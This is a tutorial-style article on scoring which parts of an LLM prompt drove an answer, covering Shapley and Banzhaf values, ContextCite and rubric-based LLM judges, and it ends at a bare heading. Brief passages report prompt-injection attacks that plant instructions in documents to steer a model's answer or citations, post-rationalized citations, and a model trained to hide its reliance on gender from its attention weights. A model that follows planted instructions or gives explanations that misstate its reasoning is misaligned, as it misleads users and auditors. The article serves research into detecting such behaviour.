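# Evaluating explanations of LLM outputs against Shapley values and LLM judges

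## What does it mean for part of a prompt to drive an answer?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The prompt it responds to usually contains much more than the user's question. Developers put instructions at the top, and many systems first run a search and add the documents they find, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When the answer is wrong, someone will want to know which part of the prompt was responsible. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) describe how Google's AI search summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the prompt included a joke comment from Reddit.

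An attribution scores each part of a prompt by how much it contributed to the answer. The researcher has to decide what counts as a part. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) define an attribution method as a function that takes d parts and returns d numbers. A part can be a document, paragraph, sentence or word, but they mostly use sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also scores sentences from the intermediate "thoughts" that some models write before they answer. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) assign credit to whole agents, meaning LLMs with separate roles in a joint task, rather than to parts of a prompt.

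The researcher also has to decide what about the output to explain, a choice that is easier to overlook. In ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the probability of the model's original answer, or of one sentence in it. In *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025) use the model's scores for the words of the correct answer, even if the model would have written something else. This suits their goal of training a search component to fetch helpful passages. But a passage that leads the model to make a mistake should get a high score under ContextCite's choice and a low one under theirs. A third option is to have the model write a new answer from a prompt with some parts removed, then grade that answer. Each option defines a value function v(S), which assigns a number to the result when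 only the parts in the set S are present.

Suppose a doctor asks a model what dose of a drug to give a patient, and the prompt includes three notes. Notes A and B both state the standard dose. Note C says that this patient needs half the standard dose. Someone runs the model with every combination of notes and marks each answer out of 10.

| Notes in the prompt | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
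|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The standard dose alone earns some marks, but note C alone earns none, since half of an unknown dose is still unknown. Combining C with either A or B earns full marks, and a second copy of the standard dose adds nothing.

### Support, use and counterfactual effect

Saying that note C drove the answer could mean three things. It could mean that C supports the answer, which a reader can check by comparing the two texts, without running the model. It could mean that the model used C in computing the answer. Or it could be a counterfactual claim that the answer would have been different without C.

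*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives names to part of this distinction. An attribution is corroborative if it points to a source that supports the output, and contributive if it points to a source that influenced the model. In that paper, influence mainly meant the influence of training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the terms to material in the prompt, and they give the clearest example of the difference, in which a model misreads a sentence and writes something false. Nothing in the prompt supports the false statement, so a search for support finds nothing, while a contributive method should find the misread sentence.

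It is harder to spot when a document supports an answer but the model didn't use it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The prompt contains a document stating that the capital is Berlin, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The citation is correct, but the model learned this fact in training and may have answered from memory, then looked for something to cite. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The answer and the citation look the same whether or not the model used the document.

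If the document is removed, the model will still say Berlin, perhaps with a slightly lower probability, so the document has little or no counterfactual effect on the answer. But the model may still have used the document when it was there. Wallat and colleagues allow for this in their account of a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information, the model may keep its statement and fall back on other evidence or on memory. ContextCite is designed to attribute an answer from memory to no part of the prompt. That is a sensible convention for measuring what the prompt added, but removing the document can't establish that the model didn't use it.

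Some evidence suggests that a document can support a statement that the model wrote without using it. Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for answering from documents, write answers with citations. They then copied a short phrase from a cited statement into another document and ran the model again. When they put the phrase into a retrieved document that the model had not cited before, the model cited that document 57% of the time. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control that the first test lacked. They also ran the same context without the planted words and subtracted that result. The planted words led the model to cite the document for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three datasets of Wikipedia-based questions,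 and for 2.9% on a set of web-based questions.

The control matters a great deal in one variant, where the experimenters plant the words in a passage that the model already cites for another sentence. The raw rate there is 79% to 90%, but the model cites these passages every time even with nothing planted, because the experimenters selected them that way. The control does not explain the drop from 57% to 14%, because the baseline for uncited passages is zero. The studies differ in model, prompt and scoring, so neither figure is much evidence about a third system.

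In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly names Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cites the article on Ledger. When they append four words of the model's answer ("Heath Ledger plays the") to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cites that summary instead. They take this as proof that the citation never showed where the answer came from. The Ledger article was still in the prompt and was plainly the better source, although the added words give the cartoon summary slight support, so even a model that reads for meaning might cite it.

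A model can use part of a prompt even when removing that part would not change the answer. This happens when another part is enough to produce the same answer. Wang and colleagues describe a prompt with two texts that each lead to the same release date for a television series, one a genuine announcement and the other a malicious instruction to output that date. Deleting either text leaves the answer unchanged because the other is sufficient. Likewise, in the dosing example, removing only note A or only note B leaves the score at 10, but removing both lowers it to 0. Whether removing A changes the answer depends on which other notes stay in the prompt, so the counterfactual question is incomplete unless it specifies them.

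### How methods produce the scores

Removal methods delete parts of the prompt and measure how the result changes. The simplest, leave-one-out, scores a part as v(all parts) minus v(all parts except that one). For the three notes, A and B each score 0 and C scores 10 − 4 = 6. The method needs only one run per part plus one for the full prompt, and it measures the effect of each single deletion exactly. But it gives no credit to the standard dose, without which the answer would be worthless. In *JoPA*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2025) object more generally to methods that treat the pieces of a prompt independently, and instead search for combinations of pieces that jointly produce the answer.

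Another removal approach fits a regression to many reduced prompts. LIME, an older technique for explaining classifiers, works this way, and ContextCite adapts it to text generation. ContextCite draws random subsets of the prompt's parts, including each part with probability 1/2, and computes the probability p of the original answer under each reduced prompt. It converts p to log(p/(1 − p)), which suits a regression better because it is unbounded. It then fits a linear model that predicts this value as a constant plus one weight for each part present, with a penalty (LASSO) that pushes most weights to zero. The weights are the attribution. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 reduced prompts were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences. They explain that so few are enough because a given statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences.

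The weak point is the assumption that contributions add up. An ordinary least-squares fit to all eight scores in the dosing table gives A and B a weight of 3.5 each and C a weight of 4.5, with a constant of −0.5. It therefore predicts a score of 4 for note C alone, but the table gives 0. The fit does show that the standard dose matters, though, which leave-one-out did not.

Gradient and attention methods look inside the model instead of editing the prompt. A gradient method measures how sharply the probability of the answer responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each token, and adds up the sizes of those responses over a part of the prompt. An attention method adds up the weights the model uses at each layer to mix in information from earlier tokens. Both take little compute but need access to the model's internals. Their results are mixed. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests,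 attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, and Wang and colleagues find gradients too noisy for long prompts. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pay minimal attention to "he" and "she" while it still relied on gender, so its attention weights would have misled anyone checking it for bias.

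Finally, one can ask a model. The prompt may tell the model to cite its sources as it writes, or a second LLM may read the prompt and the answer and say which parts mattered. This takes little compute. But the reply is generated text like any other, and Wang and colleagues show that an attacker who plants instructions in a document can make a model cite the wrong texts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) still reports that self-explanations help other models predict what the explained model will do. It classes about 7% of explanations from frontier models, and about 15% from two very small ones, as highly misleading, meaning that they caused every predicting model to be wrong. Those explanations were in prose, though, and predicting a decision is easier than dividing credit among notes.

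### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

With several methods giving different scores, the obvious next step is to ask which is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two things that "correct" might mean. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people. (Some writers also use "faithfulness" for an answer that sticks to the text it was given, a different property that *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) finds researchers often confuse with this one.)

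Lyu and colleagues give an extreme example of each property. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If we asked readers which words they would have relied on and gave their answers back to them as the explanation, it would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg show that an explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights go with the right answers, but none of the highlights would accurately describe the model's reasoning.

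Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the scores cannot be tested against human labels, as is usual in machine learning. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful or supply correct labels for it, because if they understood the model well enough to do either, they would not need the explanation. A doctor may say that note C ought to matter most, but that is a judgment about medicine, and the model may have reached the right dose another way.

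Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, and the results conflict. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, cite a finding that the explanations that do best on one removal-based test can do worst on another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, attributes this to each test making its own assumptions, since the decision process cannot be observed directly.

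Credit scores have a further difficulty that better measurement would not remove. The dosing table already lists the value of every possible combination of notes, yet leave-one-out gives the three notes scores of 0, 0 and 6, while the regression gives them 3.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Both calculations are correct, but they summarise the same eight numbers by different rules. When parts overlap or depend on each other, somebody has to choose a rule for splitting the credit, and the choice depends partly on what the scores are for.

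Some comparisons of attribution methods check the scores against the effects of removing parts of the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the parts that a method scores highest and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. They also test whether the scores predict the effect of removing random sets of parts. Other comparisons choose one rule for dividing credit among the parts and measure how close each method's scores are to the resulting scores, called a reference attribution. For the reference, Jiang and colleagues use exact Shapley values, which average a part's effect over all the orders in which the parts could be added. An LLM's overall verdict could also serve as a reference. An "error" measured against a reference attribution is a distance from the chosen scores, so how well it measures faithfulness depends on how good the reference is.

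### Three jobs for an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to evaluate something. In this field it can do three quite different jobs, and papers tend to call it "the judge" in all of them.

An LLM judge can score an answer given the doctor's question and often a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). It returns a number, such as the 4 for notes A and B together. Its input doesn't need to include which notes were in the prompt. Scoring the answers to all the reduced prompts gives a researcher the table needed to calculate Shapley values.

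A judge can also assign credit directly. It is given the question, all three notes and the final answer once, with nothing removed, and estimates how much each note contributed. A judge used this way is a holistic judge. Its output is an attribution and needs checking as much as any other. Jiang and colleagues use both roles in a single experiment. They compute exact Shapley values from a judge's rubric scores for the answers and use those values as their reference. A holistic judge is one of the methods they compare with that reference.

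An LLM judge can also grade explanations. Someone gives it a finished attribution, such as the claim that C mattered and that A and B did not, and asks how good it is. A judge that has only the text to go on is in much the same position as Jacovi and Goldberg's human raters, and may well reward whatever sounds convincing. Mistakes in the judge's three jobs have different effects. If it mis-scores an answer, every method in the comparison is measured against a faulty reference. A poor holistic judge affects only its own result, unless someone has made it the reference. A poor grader can pick the wrong explanation as the best without affecting any of the scores.

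## How is credit divided with Shapley values?

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a profit among people who earned it together. This is difficult because what each person adds depends on who is already there, and the same is true of the three notes. Note A adds 4 marks to an empty prompt, 10 if note C is already present, and nothing if note B is. Under Shapley's rule, participants join one at a time, and each one's share is the average change in the total when they join, taken over every possible order.

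Three notes can be added in six orders. In the first row of this table, note A raises the score from 0 to 4, note B leaves it at 4, and note C raises it to 10.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The Shapley values are therefore 3 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. The orders are used only in the calculation. When the model runs on notes A and C, the notes keep their usual positions in the prompt, whichever joined first.

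Written as a formula, the average is

φᵢ = (1/m!) × Σ_ω [ v(Pᵢ(ω) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(ω)) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of part i, and m is the number of parts. The parts can join in m! possible orders, where m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1. Each ω is one order, and Σ_ω adds up the results for all of them. Pᵢ(ω) is the set of parts that join before i in that order, and ∪ {i} adds i to the set. The expression in square brackets is the marginal contribution of i, the change in value when i joins.

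Many orders put the same parts before i, in a different sequence, and the marginal contribution is the same in all of them. Grouping those orders gives the second form of the formula:

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all parts. S runs over every subset of N that leaves out i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the parts of S come before i, since there are |S|! ways to arrange the parts before i and (m − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. For note A the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for {B}, 1/6 for {C} and 1/3 for {B, C}. The sum is 4/3 + 0 + 10/6 + 0 = 3, as before.

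Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the value of every subset of parts. Each part is either in or out, so m parts have 2^m subsets. There are 8 subsets for three notes, 1,024 for ten parts, more than a million for twenty, and about 563 trillion for a prompt of 49 words.

### Four axioms

Shapley set out four conditions, called axioms, and proved that averaging over orders is the only rule that satisfies all of them. Other rules might also seem fair, but each violates at least one axiom.

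Efficiency means the scores add up to v(all parts) − v(no parts). The notes share 10 marks, and 3 + 3 + 4 = 10. If the model could earn 2 marks without any notes, the notes would share only 8. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) proposes paying publishers whose pages an AI search engine uses, and efficiency ensures that the payments add up to the budget.

Symmetry means that two parts get equal credit if they add the same amount to the score of every set that contains neither. Notes A and B meet this condition, so they get equal credit. An explanation can't give A more credit for looking more authoritative or coming first in the prompt, unless that changes a score in the table.

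The null player axiom gives zero credit to a part that does not change the value of any reduced prompt it is added to. Deleting note A from the full prompt changes nothing, but A is not a null player, because adding it to an empty prompt raises the value by 4 marks.

Additivity means that the attribution for a sum equals the sum of the attributions for its parts. For example, if a judge gives some marks for the dose and others for a warning about side effects, adding the attributions for the two sets of marks gives the attribution for the total.

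Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized Shapley values for explaining machine-learning models, under the name SHAP. They derive the same formula from a slightly different list of conditions. One of these, which they call consistency, requires that a part's score not fall if the model changes so that the part adds at least as much as before in every context.

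All of this assumes that the value function v has already been chosen. Shapley's proof holds whether v is a careful grade or a meaningless one, so choosing v well is a separate problem.

### Why duplicated evidence defeats leave-one-out

Leave-one-out scores each part by how many marks are lost when it is removed from the full prompt, which gave the notes 0, 0 and 6. This rule satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity, but not efficiency, because the scores add up to only 6 of the 10 marks.

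This is because leave-one-out considers only what a part adds when it joins last, and by then Note A's duplicate is always present. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, gives a starker case with two parts, each of which earns 2 points alone, while both together also earn 2. Leave-one-out gives each part zero, so none of the 2 points is credited, whereas the Shapley value of each part is 1.

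Scoring each part alone has the reverse weakness. Wang and colleagues describe a model that is given "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" and infers that Alice is taller than Charlie. Neither sentence is enough without the other, so both may score low. In the dosing example, scoring each note alone gives 4, 4 and 0, with the 0 going to the note about this particular patient. The Shapley value counts what a part adds when it joins first, when it joins last, and at every position in between.

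Leave-one-out is still the right calculation for some purposes. A doctor who wants to remove one note from the prompt needs to know that it can be A or B but not C, and scores of 3, 3 and 4 don't show that.

### Estimating the values from fewer prompts

Nobody can score 563 trillion prompts, so for longer prompts researchers estimate. The most direct way is to sample orders:

1. Shuffle the parts at random and score the prompt with none of them present.
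2. Add the parts one at a time in the shuffled order, and score the result after each addition.
3. Credit each change in the score to the part just added.
4. Repeat with new shuffles and average the changes for each part.

The changes within one order always sum to the full total, so these estimates satisfy efficiency even when only one order is sampled. But they are noisy, since a single order could give note A a score of 0, 4 or 10. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

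A common refinement follows each random order with its reverse, which *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) describes as antithetic sampling. A part that joined early then joins late, and the two results tend to balance. The six orders for the notes form three such pairs, and A's average within a pair is 2, 2 or 5, much closer to its Shapley value of 3 than many of the single results are. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) shows that pairing helps for a given part only if its contributions in an order and in the reverse are negatively correlated, and that it can make the estimate worse if they are positively correlated. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that a single order and its reverse give exact values if no interaction involves more than two parts. The dosing example doesn't meet this condition,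 because how much A and C gain from each other depends on whether B is present.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses regression instead. Like ContextCite, it predicts the value of a reduced prompt as a constant plus a weight for each part present. It differs in two ways. The constant must equal v(no parts) and the weights must add up to v(all parts) − v(no parts). And each remaining subset S counts in the fit with a weight of

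(m − 1) / [ C(m, |S|) × |S| × (m − |S|) ]

where C(m, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten parts, a subset of one part counts 70 times as much as a subset of five. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, explains that a single part's effect is most visible in very small and very large subsets. A fit to all the subsets with these weights gives exactly the Shapley values.

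With only three notes, KernelSHAP gives all six intermediate subsets the same weight, so it differs from an ordinary least-squares fit only in its constraints. The ordinary fit gave the notes weights of 3.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Forcing the constant to be 0 and the notes' weights to sum to 10 changes these to 3, 3 and 4.

In practice one scores the empty and full prompts, draws other subsets at random in proportion to their weights, scores those, and fits the regression under the constraints. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, compared this procedure with a provably unbiased version. They recommend the original because it had negligible bias and much lower variance. They also recommend pairing each sampled subset with its complement, the set of parts it leaves out.

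*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why that works. Shapley values depend only on the differences between the value of each subset and the value of its complement. If the judge gave one extra mark both to the answer from note A alone and to the answer from B and C together, no note's Shapley value would change. Pairing each subset with its complement removes this shared component from the regression. Reversing an order has a similar effect, since the parts that join first in one order join last in the other. Experiments are needed to determine how accurate these estimates are for a given number of model calls.

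### Banzhaf values

The Banzhaf value uses the same marginal contributions but takes a plain average over the subsets:

βᵢ = (1/2^(m−1)) × Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Note A adds 4 to the empty set, 0 to {B}, 10 to {C} and 0 to {B, C}, so its Banzhaf value is 14/4 = 3.5. B also gets 3.5, and C gets (0 + 6 + 6 + 6)/4 = 4.5. These values sum to 11.5, although the notes earned only 10 marks, so they violate efficiency. Scaling them to sum to 10 would violate additivity, since only Shapley's rule satisfies all four axioms.

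These are also the weights from the ordinary least-squares fit, because a linear fit in which every subset counts equally always produces Banzhaf values. ContextCite includes each part with probability 1/2, so apart from its log transformation and its penalty on non-zero weights, it is closer to Banzhaf's rule than to Shapley's.

The Shapley and Banzhaf rules hardly differ for three notes, but with many parts they emphasize quite different subsets. Shapley's formula gives each subset size the same total weight, so nearly empty and nearly full prompts matter as much as half-full ones. Banzhaf's rule weights every subset equally, and most subsets of a 49-word prompt contain about half the words, so half-full prompts dominate the result. Shapley values add up to the total, a property called efficiency, which is a reason to prefer them for dividing a total into shares. Efficiency matters less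 for finding the most influential parts.

### What researchers have found in prompts

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024) presented an early application to language models in *TokenSHAP*. They removed words from a prompt, had the model respond to the rest, and measured how similar the new response was to the original by comparing their words, giving rarer words more weight. To test the method, they inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these scored lower than the real words. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when they asked Llama 3 to rate the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no gap on average, so the 0.017 suggests that the test is noisy, and TokenSHAP's lead over random scores, 0.016, is no larger than that gap.

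TokenSHAP's scores may not be Shapley values. The paper's text describes a correct sampling scheme, which picks a subset size at random and then a subset of that size. But the paper's algorithm draws uniformly from all subsets and adds every subset that lacks exactly one word. It then scores each word by subtracting the average similarity without the word from the average with it. If all subsets are used, this calculation gives Banzhaf values. In the dosing table, the scores average 7 with note A and 3.5 without it, a difference of 3.5.

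Market researchers have begun to use language models as stand-ins for customers, and Mohammadi asks how much of a model's choice depends on the products. In the main example, the model replies with one letter to choose between flight A, a five-hour trip for $200, and flight B, a two-hour trip for $350. The value is the log-odds of answering "A", which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "A" to the probability of "B". Mohammadi splits the prompt into 49 parts, mostly single words, replaces each absent word with an underscore, and samples 1,000 orders. The paper dates from 2024 and was later updated with results from newer models.

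For Meta's Muse Glimmer, the two prices and two travel times together received 11.2% of the credit, measured by the absolute values of the scores. The "B." at the end of the instruction received the largest score. Across four models and three kinds of product, the median share of credit for the product details never exceeded 40.1%.

The models do take prices into account. In ten versions of the flight question, one flight was better on price or travel time and no worse on the other, and every model chose it every time. Deleting any one price or travel time from Muse Glimmer's full prompt moved the log-odds by 1.50 to 2.31, but the Shapley values of those four parts were between 0.03 and 0.37 in size. The prompt has 49 parts, so these four would get 8.2% of the credit if all the scores were the same size. The Shapley values also add up to the difference between the real question and a page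 of underscores, so much of the credit goes to the words that make it a question.

Mohammadi's other experiment is better evidence that presentation matters. The parts are ten harmless edits, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or adding a blank line, and a $150 change in the price of flight A. Mohammadi scored all 2,048 combinations of these eleven parts. For Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the sixteen flight questions. For two Gemma 4 models, the price change received more credit than the edits on three quarters of the questions.

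*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) studies anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull an estimate towards it. One prompt reports that a spinner stopped at 10 or at 65, asks whether the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations is higher or lower than that, and then asks for a guess. The prompt has four parts: the scene, the number, the comparison and the request for a guess. The value of each subset of these parts is the log-probability of a candidate answer between 0% and 100%. Four parts have only 16 subsets, so Valencia-Clavijo could calculate Banzhaf values exactly.

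In six older open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, the higher number usually raised the estimate. But the number's Banzhaf value did not always rise too, and in GPT-Neo-125M it frequently fell. Valencia-Clavijo concludes that anchoring does not necessarily mean that the number contributes more. The mismatch may be partly due to the study averaging the values over all 101 candidate answers, since a number that makes high answers more likely and low answers less likely can leave that average unchanged.

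### Objections to the rule

Suppose the prompt contained only notes A and C. A alone earns 4 marks, C alone earns 0, and together they earn 10, so 6 marks come from the combination. Shapley's rule splits these 6 equally, which gives A 7 and C 3. The usual defence of the equal split is that the 6 marks require both notes, so any unequal split must rely on information from outside the table. A doctor might still object that C should get all 6 because it is the only note about this patient, but the table does not include that fact.

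That is a good defence of Shapley values as a neutral default, but they are not best for every purpose. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) allows other weights on the marginal contributions. In its tests on conventional prediction models, the features it ranked as influential reproduced the models' predictions better than those ranked as influential by Shapley values. Wang and colleagues object that averaging dilutes the effect of a text that matters only alongside certain other texts, so they average only the largest contributions, for example the top 20%. In the dosing example, keeping only the largest of each text's six contributions gives A and B 10 each and C 6. These scores would help someone searching for influential texts, but they can't be used as shares of 10 marks because they add up to 26.

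The division also depends on what counts as a part. Adding note B, which only repeats A's information, raises C's credit from 3 to 4, although neither C nor the final answer has changed. Mohammadi found a large effect of this kind. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the prices and travel times received a median of 19.1% of the credit when every word was a separate part, and 64.7% when all the other words formed a single part. Mohammadi responds by reporting the choice of parts with every result. That is reasonable, but it means that a finding such as "most of the credit went to the wording" applies to one way of dividing the prompt.

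An average can also hide effects that cancel out. Putting both flights on one line raised Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered them by 0.38 when it came last. That edit's Shapley value among the ten edits was −0.08. Mohammadi therefore reports each part's effect on its own and its leave-one-out effect beside its Shapley value. Both effects come from prompts that the Shapley calculation already needs.

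The reduced prompts may also be too unnatural to reveal much about how the model handles ordinary questions. Removing the number from an anchoring prompt leaves a spinner that "stopped at" nothing, and a page of underscores is even stranger. Mohammadi replaced the underscores with empty strings and with random tokens, and also tried other scales for the score, and Qwen's median share stayed between 16.4% and 24.6%. So the result doesn't depend on one particular kind of broken text, although all the alternatives are also broken text. The edits avoid this problem because every combination of them is a question that a researcher could have written.

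Some combinations are impossible because two parts are alternatives, such as two versions of the same instruction. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) changes the formula so that each component's average covers only the prompts that could contain it. Shapley's proof assumes a value for every subset, so it does not automatically cover the changed formula. Whole documents cause less trouble than words or alternatives, since removing one note from the doctor's prompt leaves a prompt that a doctor might well have sent.

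## How do rubric scoring and rejudging put a number on an answer?

The dosing table gives every answer a mark out of 10, but a language model returns text, so calculating Shapley values requires a rule that turns each result into a number. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) call such a rule a scalarizer in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, and compare six of them in their attribution method, MExGen. One uses the probability of the original answer, and the other five measure how similar a new answer is to the original. An LLM judge can also grade the new answer without comparing it with the original.

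### Probability, similarity and quality

Like ContextCite, MExGen can use the probability of the original answer under each reduced prompt. It averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens:

v(S) = (1/ℓ) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, S)

Here ℓ is the number of tokens in the original answer, yₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigns to yₜ given the earlier tokens and a prompt containing only the parts in S. The model generates no new text, so sampling adds no random variation. But the calculation requires the model's probabilities for a text the researcher chooses, and many commercial services return only text.

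Similarity scoring needs only the text of the answers. The model writes a new answer from each reduced prompt, and a second program compares it with the original answer. MExGen's options include comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and using a small model to estimate whether the original answer implies the new one. TokenSHAP's word comparison is a simpler similarity measure.

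| Value | What it requires | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original answer | The model's token probabilities | Which parts made this exact answer likely? |
| Similarity of a new answer to the original | Text from the model and a way to compare texts | Which parts keep the answer close to this one? |
| Judge's score for a new answer | Text from the model, a judge and a grading standard | Which parts make the answer good? |

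A part of the prompt can change the wording of an answer without changing its quality. Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate their method with the question of where Beyoncé was born. The original answer is that she was born and raised in Houston. When "and raised" is removed from the prompt, the model answers that she was born in Houston, and the similarity score drops from 1.0 to 0.4. The removed words would get credit even though both answers are correct. Conversely, a one-character change in an answer, such as recommending 50 mg instead of 5 mg, could kill the patient.

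The choice of scalarizer also affects how the parts rank in importance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the scalarizers' rankings for one model's news summaries, using a correlation where 1 means an identical order. The probability-based ranking had correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with the text-based ones, while the most similar pair of text-based rankings reached 0.95. When they tested attributions by deleting the highest-scoring parts, a scalarizer's attributions generally did best if they measured the damage with that same scalarizer. Attributions based on probability did well under all the measures they tried, so they recommend using probability where it is available.

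### Scoring with a rubric

A judge could simply give an answer a mark out of 10, but a rubric makes the standard explicit. Jiang and colleagues write the score of a text z as

v(z) = Σₖ wₖ rₖ(z)

where rₖ(z) is 1 if the text meets criterion k and 0 if it does not, and wₖ is the number of points for that criterion.

They use rubrics from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), 262 physicians developed its 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues give two examples in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). An answer earns 7 points if it says that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. About 30% of the criteria in their sample had negative point values.

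The judge reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion, then returns true or false. For a negative criterion, "true" means the answer contains the bad behaviour. The program adds the points for the true criteria and divides by the total of the positive points. An answer therefore scores below zero if its negative points outweigh its positive ones.

Here is a rubric that would produce the marks in the dosing table, with a negative criterion added in the third row. The last three columns show how Shapley's rule divides the points among the notes.

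| Criterion | Points | Notes that lead the model to meet it | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the standard dose | +4 | A or B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Recommends half that dose for this patient | +6 | C with A or B | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Recommends the full dose for this patient | −6 | A or B, without C | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Total | | | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Without the third criterion, the notes get 3, 3 and 4, as before. The answer from the full prompt still scores 10 marks when the criterion is added, because that answer recommends the right dose. But an answer from note A alone now scores −2, and note C gets most of the credit because it prevents an overdose. A doctor who thought 4 was too little for note C, the only note about this patient, could increase its share by changing the rubric, without changing Shapley's rule. Shapley values are additive, so each note's total is the sum of its column.

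Small differences in scoring rules can change an attribution. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* lets individual scores go below zero and limits only the average to the range from 0 to 1, while the scoring code in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) limits every answer's score to that range. Limiting every score makes a modest difference to a benchmark, but it hides harm in an attribution. If the lowest possible mark in the dosing example is 0, the notes' scores change from 1, 1 and 8 to about 1.7, 1.7 and 6.7. The result is also no longer a sum over criteria, so nobody can split it by row as in the table. HealthBench Professional, a newer version, adjusts each grade for the length of the response, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes. Under such a rule, an instruction to be brief could earn credit even if it changed nothing of medical importance.

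Agnoli and colleagues checked HealthBench's GPT-4.1 judge on 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded. The judge agreed with physicians slightly more (0.707, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the physicians agreed with each other (0.681). This is decent evidence that the judge can tell whether an answer meets a criterion, but not that the criteria have the right weights. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because people set the weights by hand without a clear reason for ranking one point above another. In the dosing example, a different penalty for the overdose would change the Shapley values.

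The choice of criteria can matter more than the choice of judge. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) graded security reports with checklists and passed a report only if it met every check. Between 96% and 98% of the correct reports passed with handwritten checks, but only 2% to 8% passed with checks written by a model. Switching between three Claude models as judges changed these rates by a few percentage points. The model-written checks required things the task hadn't requested, such as advice on fixing the problems. In an attribution, a criterion like that would move credit to whatever part of the prompt led the model to include the unrequested content.

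A high rubric score also does not show that an answer came from the documents in the prompt. Agnoli and colleagues graded Google's AI search summaries and found no relationship between medical accuracy and how well the cited pages supported the statements.

### Itemised and holistic grading

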